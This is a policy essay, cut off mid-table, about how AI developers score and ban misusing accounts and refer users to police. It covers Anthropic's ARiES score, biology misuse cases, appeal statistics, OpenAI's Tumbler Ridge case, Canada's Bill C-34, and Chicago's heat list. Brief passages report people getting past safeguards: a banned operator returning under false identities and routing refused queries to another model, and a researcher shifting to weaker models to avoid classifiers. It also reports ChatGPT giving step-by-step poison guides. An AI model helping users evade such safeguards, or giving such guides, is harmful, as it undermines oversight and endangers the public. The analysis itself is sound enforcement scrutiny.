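*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) introduced Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, in June. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. It is based on the user's activity in the Claude app, the coding agent Claude Code and the API, along with classifier results and intelligence from public and internal sources. The total puts an account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

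Security analysts traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack missing any one of the three fails. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which accounts defenders should look at first. A factor can be zero simply because nobody has evidence of it yet. If someone openly plans an attack and has used Claude to build working malware, but has no known victim, multiplication gives a risk of zero while there is still time to intervene.

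Their other example is an inexperienced user with no harmful intent who plays with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread from computer to computer. The table compares this user with two others, using invented marks out of 10. The three signals have equal weight, and both totals are converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| User | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
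|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental inventor | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 50 |
| Mid-level criminal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Malicious user who gets almost no help | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 37 |

Addition keeps the accidental inventor's score high enough to notice, which is what Guru and colleagues wanted. But it gives the inventor the same score as the criminal, and a higher one than the only user with strong malicious intent. That ranking would be a bad way to decide whom to ban, though it is reasonable for deciding which code to worry about.

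A vaccine researcher would have the same problem if a developer scored biology this way. The researcher has no harmful intent but gets a lot of help from the model and works on a virus that could kill many people, so two of the three signals are high. Guru and colleagues describe their scores as measures of how concerning a case is and accept that they don't predict whether an attack will succeed, but a case can be very concerning even when the person has done nothing wrong.

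### A ranking of 832 offenders

Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

The mean score was 46.8. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute the rise partly to users who wanted help inside networks they had already broken into, whereas earlier users had mostly wanted help preparing. They add that better detection may have contributed. Better models might also have raised scores, because the score includes the model's contribution, which could grow even if users kept asking for the same things.

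Some traditional warning signs were of little use. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for only 7% or 8% of the variation. The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out long stretches of an attack without human help.

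Lateral movement, spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network, was a better marker. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it, and their average score was 56.4, about 10 points higher than everyone else's. This gap may be partly circular, because lateral movement is among the activities that the score weights most heavily. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the total score before correlating the two, and lateral movement would need the same treatment before the gap could count as a finding.

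The larger limit is that every account in the study had already been banned. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger group of banned ones because their records were detailed enough to analyse. Because the data include no innocent accounts, nobody can use them to calculate a false positive rate or precision. The study ranks only offenders, so it can't show how an ordinary user would score.

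The selection also affects the correlations. The number of attack techniques in an account might distinguish attackers from ordinary users quite well, even though it barely helps to rank the attackers. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players are best, but a good way to tell professionals from other people.

The hardest innocent users to classify would be penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems. They steal passwords and move through networks with the owner's permission. Their accounts could easily score high on both the model's contribution and potential impact. The study does not indicate how many would fall into the same tier as criminals.

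This matters beyond the study because Anthropic is using the results to look for new cases, by expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores. Those techniques distinguish serious attackers from minor ones, but they may not distinguish attackers from people who use them in legitimate work. Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals should protect those who join it.

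### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support developing biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence from its own platform.

An investigation can start with a classifier flag or a tip. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's page about its investigators, lists tips from enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. The investigators review what the user did, try to work out who is behind it, and ban the accounts involved.

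The first biological case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

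The classifier had blocked every exchange related to the request, so a system that judged only messages would have taken no further action. Anthropic investigated further because of the content combined with the institution. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and told the affected AI companies and government authorities.

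The platform's operator was back within days. Within weeks the operator was working from new accounts under new identities, and had changed the platform to send a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of the write-ups. A law-abiding scientist banned by mistake would probably not open an account under a false name, and so would lose much more than this operator did.

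In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical. The classifiers probably did more to limit the harm than the eventual ban.

The third case involved a single account that turned out to belong to a reseller, whose more than a dozen unrelated customers sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer used Claude to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the research was explicitly about weakening a virus. An account score would have combined this customer's requests with everyone else's. That could have hidden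 the orthopoxvirus work among ordinary requests, or made the other customers appear to be working on viruses too.

The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a collection of venom molecules and software to optimise them, with the stated aim of developing painkillers and antidepressants. The other redesigned a range of toxins for a national research programme, mostly in a therapeutic context, and asked Claude to keep some descriptions vague in progress reports. The classifier largely allowed both researchers' work. Anthropic designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, but these were experts working on new compounds.

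Anthropic banned both toxin researchers in May for using Claude from a region it doesn't serve. One advantage of this rule is that Anthropic can check where a person is without knowing what they intend. But because the bans were based on location, they aren't evidence that the research was dangerous. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country might well have kept their account, since the classifier was built to permit such work.

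### What Anthropic could not establish

Anthropic describes the people in these cases as working scientists and says, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them or their laboratories could put them at risk. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes an interview about the chikungunya grant that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and co-wrote the ARiES study, gave to *The New York Times*. Klein said Anthropic didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon. He added that gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, is concerning at a military institution.

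Others were less careful and claimed more than Anthropic had established. Volz's article opens with "several potential plots" by scientists. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Anthropic partly encouraged this reading by including the cases in a publication about "threat actors" and malicious activity, alongside cases of spies and extortionists.

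The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. A link to such an institution therefore indicated sensitive research less than half the time. How many of the efforts, if any, involved weapons work is unknown.

McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, made even this mild finding sound worse. It reported that Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity", but didn't mention that most were ordinary. Anonymity was the scientists' main protection. If Anthropic had named the laboratories, people doing routine civilian research could now be explaining to employers and journals why they appeared in a story about bioweapons.

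### Can an employer or a country fill the gap?

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use fields, so it can't allow all the beneficial work while stopping all the harmful work. Anthropic says developers will therefore need account and institutional signals to check that users are legitimate, as well as some retained data. It thinks the most powerful biological capabilities should be available only through trusted access.

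The first part of this is convincing, because no amount of training can reveal a difference that isn't in the text. Sometimes even the user doesn't know what the work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Even a developer who knew such a researcher's intentions perfectly would have found nothing wrong with them.

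Biopreparat also supports the second part of the argument, because only knowledge of the institution would have revealed the purpose of the work. But the five cases don't show that Anthropic has that kind of knowledge. It knew about the military institute in the chikungunya case and about state funding in both toxin cases, and still couldn't establish intent. Anthropic also selected the cases as notable examples, so they can't show how well the same signals would sort a representative group of biologists.

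Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the main objection, from Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. All the pathogens in the cases occur naturally in some part of the world and threaten public health there, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military affiliation doesn't make a project part of a weapons programme, since the American military sponsors research on infectious diseases to protect its own troops. To judge whether research belongs to such a programme, Koblentz would look at the scientist's publications, the institution, its funding and other evidence that the country has an active programme. An intelligence analyst might need weeks to do this for one person, and a risk score that gives points for "military institute" leaves out nearly all of that analysis.

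Koblentz also says that although secrecy can be a sign of a weapons program, the scientists who got around Anthropic's regional blocks may simply have wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, whom Gounder doesn't name, thinks the cases are consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the same help that colleagues in America and Europe get.

This objection is even stronger in terms of likelihood ratios. Everyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to get round the block, whether they want to cure malaria or build a weapon. Among those users, the evasion has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help identify who is dangerous. The request for vague progress reports may be better evidence, because most scientists in a blocked country don't need to ask for them. But that request could also have an innocent explanation, such as a funder's confidentiality rules.

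A person's country may carry some information about risk, but it does little to identify who is dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100,000 biologists use a model, and 10,000 of them live in a country with a secret weapons programme. Ten of those 10,000 work for the programme, and ten of the other 90,000 are dangerous for other reasons. A biologist in that country is then nine times as likely to be dangerous as one elsewhere. But if the developer bans the whole country, it bans 9,990 innocent people to stop ten dangerous ones, and it misses the other ten.

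Weber would accept slower research for innocent scientists. He told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and that this makes it imperative to deny their researchers access to such capable models. If one success could cause a pandemic, denying access to ten dangerous researchers may justify slowing the work of 9,990 innocent ones. The case is much weaker if those ten can return within days, as the operator in the chikungunya case did, because the ban would then mostly slow the people who respect it.

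The argument could justify withholding a few dangerous capabilities from a whole group, but not treating each member as a suspect. A scientist who can't use an advanced virology tool because of a regional rule loses something useful. If the same rule gives their account a high risk score, they may face closer monitoring and, in the worst case, a report to the authorities, although nobody has learned anything about them personally.

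The American government briefly tried a much broader version in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. A rule like this treats a Canadian cancer researcher in Boston and a North Korean weapons scientist as the same risk. To block only foreign nationals, a developer would also have to know every user's nationality, which an internet connection doesn't reveal.

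The chikungunya case suggests a more defensible use of institutional signals. There the institution mattered only in combination with a worrying request, and it first led Anthropic to look more closely. Investigators can reasonably use an employer or country to help decide which flagged accounts to open first. Either should also be able to count in a user's favour, for example when a flagged virologist turns out to work at a public vaccine laboratory.

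At present, AI companies largely decide which institutions count as suspicious. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Governments know far more about foreign weapons programmes than these companies do, but the June order shows that government involvement doesn't guarantee a more careful distinction.

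### Bans, appeals and reversals

People whose accounts are banned can appeal, and Anthropic publishes the totals every six months on its Transparency Hub. The latest figures, published in July (Anthropic, 2026), include almost eight times as many bans as those for the previous half-year. The earlier rows of the table come from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions of the page. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

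| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

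In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed fewer than four bans in every thousand. These figures don't show that more than 99.6% of the bans were correct.

The main reason is that there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Some of the people who didn't appeal were surely guilty. According to Anthropic's September findings, one Chinese AI company reached Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Whoever runs such a network can replace a lost account more easily than appeal. But innocent people also fail to appeal. They may not know they can, may expect to lose, or may switch to another company's model.

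Reviewers can also reject justified appeals, especially if they see only the transcript that led to the ban. Together, these two effects can hide many errors. Suppose that 210,000 of the 11.4 million bans were mistaken, that 40% of the innocent users appealed, and that reviewers recognised half of the mistakes they saw. Anthropic would then have reversed 42,000 bans, the published number, although it had wrongly banned five times as many people. It would also have reversed 42,000 if it had made only that many mistakes and corrected them all, so readers can't tell from the published totals which happened. Some reversals may also have been second chances for users who had broken a rule, rather than corrections.

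The rise in successful appeals, from 3.3% to 10.6%, is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become better at finding mistakes. In six months, 42,000 users got their accounts back through appeals.

Anthropic has some financial reason not to ban accounts too freely. Customers who broke its rules provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This may protect large business customers from hasty bans, but it does little for a single biologist, whose subscription brings in almost no revenue.

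Readers can learn especially little about biology from the totals, because they combine every kind of violation. If 1,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026 had been of biologists, and half of those had been mistaken, the 500 errors would have been about 0.004% of all bans, too few to notice in the published rate. Readers would need separate figures for bans, appeals and reversals in biological cases to judge Anthropic's enforcement there. Even those figures would leave out people like the toxin researchers, whom Anthropic banned because of their location. An appeal could confirm that they were in an unsupported region without anyone asking whether their research was dangerous.

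## When a flagged account is reported to the police

Developers can't undo a police visit the way they may be able to reverse a wrongful ban. OpenAI and Anthropic report only a small number of users to the police for threatening violence. The case that most changed OpenAI's approach involved a school shooting rather than biological misuse.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia who had been writing about gun violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it. A spokeswoman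 later said the activity hadn't met the company's threshold for reporting, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

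OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after it learned of the attack. Once the attacker's name became public, the company found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning banned users had missed.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI in Ottawa two weeks after the shooting and called the meeting "disappointing", according to the news report *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. Two days later Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent the government a letter promising that the company would set up a direct line to the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. The province's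 premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

The ban could do little to prevent a shooting, because a person planning one may not need a chatbot. The conversations are then most useful as a warning, and a ban doesn't pass that warning on to anyone. A ban does more in biology, where the model's help is itself the main danger, because it takes away something the attacker needs.

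### The same rule with less evidence

OpenAI's current rule is worded almost the same as the old one. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says that OpenAI notifies the police when "conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Trained staff review flagged accounts, and a small number of serious cases get a deeper investigation using "structured criteria" that OpenAI hasn't published. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

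The main change is that OpenAI now needs less evidence to report an account. Under its current criteria, OpenAI accepts that a user may be about to attack someone even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

That is a big change, because the attack came eight months after the ban. Either OpenAI now treats a danger that may be many months away as imminent, or the account contained signs of something sooner. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has not released the conversations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company refused a request for them from the government of British Columbia. Requiring that a danger be imminent keeps the number of reports down, because far more people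 write something violent in a year than appear ready to act on it within the week.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the work began before the shooting. She didn't mention any review of accounts banned while the older, stricter criteria for reporting were in place. If the new criteria were ready in time, such a review might have identified the Tumbler Ridge account early enough for a report to help. A developer that lowers its reporting threshold should at least recheck its most serious recent bans.

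### More than 200 reports, and no published outcomes

OpenAI used to refer 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of another *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Some employees wanted to report more cases, but the legal team argued for users' privacy.

From July to September 2026, the company made over 200 such referrals (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before. The two figures come from different sources and may not count exactly the same thing, but user growth can't explain a difference that large.

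OpenAI says the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It hasn't said how many led to an arrest or a charge, how many the police dismissed, or which countries they concerned. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for child-safety reports and government data requests but none for reports of planned violence. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures on referrals.

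In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks, one of them from a user who allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report.

News reports describe how a few individual cases ended. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went and planned to wait for her in a car park. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which alerted the local police. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation, according to Park Ji-eun's Korean-language report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026). He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. Almost any referral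 rule should catch a case like this, since he named a victim, a method and a deadline.

Police in Brazil arrested a farmer after the FBI passed on a tip from OpenAI. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers in conversations with ChatGPT over two months. His lawyer denies the accusation. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. Rijo reports that the lawyer also argues OpenAI handed over only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't see whether he was answering a question, continuing a story or responding to encouragement. A developer that reports a user should send both sides of the conversation.

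Even complete arrest figures wouldn't be enough to work out how often OpenAI is right, because a police visit or a ban leaves the same record whether it prevented an attack or the person never intended one. It would still help to know how many referrals the police closed without finding a threat, and how many known attackers had accounts that OpenAI flagged but didn't report.

### Who gets reported when the threshold falls

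A missed attack puts strong pressure on a company to report more people. Bereaved families can sue, ministers can demand explanations, and journalists can find the employees who wanted to call the police. Someone who gets a police visit over a short story will probably tell only a few friends, so the company hears much less about mistaken reports than about missed ones.

Hindsight adds to the pressure to report accounts. British Columbia has sued OpenAI and states in its complaint that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That may be true, but in June 2025 nobody knew which account would matter, so a rule requiring that call would have required one for every account with similar evidence. If there were 1,000 such accounts, OpenAI would have had to make 1,000 calls. That could still be the right policy when the alternative is eight deaths, but it is a much harder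 choice than making one call.

Lowering the threshold also brings in weaker and weaker cases. In the table below, reviewers have sorted a year's most worrying accounts by strength of evidence. The first group is about as large as OpenAI's former yearly total, and the first two together are close to its current pace. The numbers of attackers are invented because nobody has published real ones.

| Evidence in the account | Accounts | Would attack | Would not attack | Non-attackers reported per attacker |
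|---|---|---|---|---|
| A target, a weapon and a date | 30 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Repeated talk of violence, no clear plan | 800 | 8 | 792 | 99 |
| Angry outbursts, violent fantasies or dark fiction | 20,000 | 4 | 19,996 | 4,999 |

A company that reports only the first group identifies 10 of the 22 attackers. If it adds the second group, it identifies eight more and reports 792 more people who wouldn't have attacked anyone. If it also adds the third group, it identifies only four more attackers and reports almost 20,000 other people. Some of those people may need help, and some may have committed a crime by making a threat, so reporting them isn't always a mistake. But most of the third group would be people who were upset or writing fiction.

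A company considering a lower threshold should look at the reports it would add rather than the average, which can hide how few of the added reports concern real attackers. Across the first two groups, one report in 46 concerns a real attacker, but in the second group alone, only one in 100 does.

Police also have limited time. If they received 20,830 reports a year instead of 30, the ten strongest cases could easily wait behind hundreds of weak ones. OpenAI has a similar problem before a case reaches the police. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

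OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, that reporting users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, describes this statement in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI has an obvious interest in defending its decision, but the concern is reasonable. A teenager who confides violent thoughts to a chatbot may be asking for help in the only way they can, and a visit from armed officers could teach them not to ask again.

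### Hundreds of biological queries and no reports

In July 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that since the previous summer, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons and make poisons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. It wasn't legally required to report the incidents to the authorities, and it reported none of them.

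The word "imminent" may partly explain why a company would report hundreds of threats of ordinary violence and none of these. OpenAI expects a biological weapon to take weeks or months to make. For most of that time no attack is imminent, and by the time one is, the model has already given the dangerous help. The rule therefore works worst for the harm that could kill the most people.

But the number of queries alone doesn't show that OpenAI should have reported all of these users. The Decoder doesn't separate weapons from poisons or estimate how many people were serious. Some were probably curious, writing thrillers or testing the safeguards. Others may have wanted to poison someone they knew, which is closer to an ordinary murder plot and fits the existing rule fairly well.

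The potential death toll is a good reason to accept more false alarms in biology. Suppose that one of 500 users would kill 1,000 people and that a police investigation would have an even chance of stopping them. Reporting all 500 users would save 500 lives on average, although 499 of the reports would be about harmless people.

With a large enough imagined death toll, this argument could justify reporting every virologist who asks about transmission. The estimated probability that a person will cause harm has to be based on evidence about that person, not just on how frightening the subject is.

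A better threshold for reporting would be evidence of intent or preparation, rather than imminence. Repeated requests in OpenAI's "biological weaponization" category would be a sensible trigger for a full investigation, and for a police report if there was no innocent explanation. Dual-use questions alone should not be enough, however many there are.

Anthropic already reports some cases without proof of intent, as it did with the chikungunya project. Two companies with similar evidence could therefore make opposite decisions about whether to report the same person.

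Developers also have a conflict of interest. If ChatGPT gave a user workable instructions for making a poison, reporting that user would also alert the authorities to OpenAI's own failure. This conflict is a good reason not to leave the decision to report entirely to the company, though there is no evidence that it is why OpenAI stayed silent.

### Should the law require a report?

After the shooting, Canada's government chose to regulate chatbots without requiring them to report users to the police. In June 2026 it introduced *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act, in the House of Commons. The bill would require a chatbot to break off the conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a person.

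The bill would also make companies explain what criteria they use, "if any", to decide when to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury. A company with no criteria could comply by saying so. Companies would have to tell a new regulator how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. These disclosures would not have to include what happened after each notification, so the regulator might not learn whether any of them were useful.

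A company that broke these rules could have to pay up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and more if it were prosecuted, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's client alert *Bill C-34* (2026). The bill isn't law yet. In early December a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

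The courts may settle the question sooner. Victims and their families have sued OpenAI in California, and British Columbia sued in federal court in San Francisco in September. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled reviewers who recommended telling the RCMP. It wants damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the province wins, developers will have a strong financial reason to report more users even without a new law.

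Supporters of a legal duty to report can point out that a developer may be the only one to see a warning, because nobody else reads a user's conversations with a chatbot. A duty would also take the decision away from executives who may worry about bad publicity, and it would make similar cases more likely to be treated alike.

American and Canadian law already require internet companies to report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. A duty to report violent conversations would produce far more mistakes. An abusive image is usually a crime in itself, and software can recognise known images, whereas a violent conversation is only weak evidence of a crime that may never happen.

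Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, sets out the privacy objection in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026). He compares a conversation with a chatbot to a search query, an email or a text message, none of which Canadians expect a company to check for the police. When the government proposed monitoring and rapid police reports for social media in 2021, critics warned that companies would report too much lawful speech. The government then included privacy protections in its next bill. Geist would prefer a law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them, which is close to what Bill C-34 does on police reports.

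Some supporters of regulation have similar doubts. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, which wants Canada to regulate chatbots, warns against starting with mandatory reports. It argues that such reports would expose private conversations on a large scale and would help only once harm was close, whereas safer design could prevent some cases from getting that far.

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, thinks even the current bill goes too far. In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article for the *Epoch Times*, he argues that vague duties and large fines will push companies to send false alarms to the police. Officers could then read private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain, and people might avoid asking about terrorism, crime or their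 own mental health.

Neilson overstates what the bill requires, since a company could meet its disclosure duty without contacting the police. OpenAI already monitors conversations, so the bill wouldn't introduce monitoring there. But he is right about the incentive. If a company risks a fine for missing a dangerous user and risks nothing by reporting a harmless one, it will report too many users, as banks tend to do with suspicious transactions.

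A duty to report would be easier to defend if it covered only specific evidence of serious violence or weapons work, required a person to review the whole conversation first, and protected companies that made a reasonable decision not to report. It should also require the police to tell the company when they find no threat. Otherwise an account could keep its high risk score after the police had cleared its user. OpenAI lets people appeal its enforcement decisions, but its April statement describes no way for a user to find out about a police report or correct the record it was based on.

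## Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

From 2012 to 2019, the Chicago police kept a list of people whom a computer model had scored for their risk of gun violence. Researchers followed the first people on the list for a year and compared them with similar people who weren't on it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published anything comparable about the accounts it flags, so the Chicago study is rare evidence of what happens to people after someone acts on their risk score.

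The department called the tool the Strategic Subject List, and reporters called it the heat list. It estimated how likely someone was to become a "party to violence" within the next 18 months, meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting. Victims and offenders overlap a lot, which is a reason to combine them. But an officer who saw only a high score couldn't tell whether the person needed protection or was a danger to someone else.

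### How the score worked

The Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model with $3.8 million in federal grants, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The first version estimated only a person's risk of being murdered, using just two facts about them. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the method.

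Suppose the police arrest Adam and Ben together, and someone later murders Ben. Adam then has a first-degree link to a homicide victim, and anyone arrested with Adam has a second-degree link. The model counted both kinds of link over five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. For some people, the model put the odds of being murdered at thousands of times those of the general public. These figures probably reflected the shape of the model's curve more than real danger, and the developers capped the scale at "500+".

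A later version scored people from 0 (extremely low risk) to 500 (extremely high risk). The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* data page lists the eight inputs. Two were how often the person had been the victim of a shooting and of an aggravated battery or assault. The others were their age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence, for drugs and for illegal use of a weapon, any gang affiliation, and whether their recent criminal activity was rising or falling. Race and sex were not inputs. But arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, so harmless members of a closely watched group could still get higher scores, as in Pollanen's example.

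Everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, whether or not they had any history of violence, so a driver arrested for speeding could have one. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores, equal to about 15% of the city's population. Someone who had been shot but never arrested had no score, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they arrested.

Most of these people were never a priority. The local news site DNAinfo (2017) reported that about 1,400 had scores of 480 or more. But the technology policy group Upturn (2017) noted that the police said they would pay closer attention to anyone who scored 250 or above.

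The score helped the police choose people for "custom notifications", visits meant to connect them with social services. District commanders could also use it as one of ten criteria for selecting repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. In March 2015, officers began mentioning scores in arrest reports.

The visits combined help with a threat. In July 2013 a police commander made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with several arrests for minor offences and one misdemeanour conviction. She knew his best friend had been killed the year before, and she warned McDaniel that he could be killed too. She also told him he would face consequences if he committed any more crimes, according to *Chicago Police Using 'Heat List' to Prevent Violence* (2013). McDaniel was later shot twice, and Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, drawing on an investigation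 by The Verge, blames the programme. One case can't show how often police attention put people in danger, but a model that predicts who will be shot leaves out that risk.

### What happened to the first 426 people

In March 2013 the department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people. It had planned to include the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone at 500 or above. But a central police office changed the selection using its own intelligence, and some districts had fewer high scorers than others. As a result, many unlisted people scored as high as people on the list, and Saunders and colleagues used them as a comparison group.

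The researchers started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one co-arrest link to a homicide victim. They estimated the probability, p, that someone with each person's age, arrest record and set of links would be on the list, then weighted that person by p/(1 − p). An 80% chance of being listed gave a weight of 4, and a 10% chance gave a weight of one-ninth. The weighted group closely resembled the listed people, with an average of 18 previous arrests compared with 19. It still had lower risk scores, so the researchers adjusted for those separately.

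The table compares the two groups over the following year. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published estimates and their standard errors.

| Outcome | Likelihood for listed people relative to similar unlisted people | Range |
|---|---|---|
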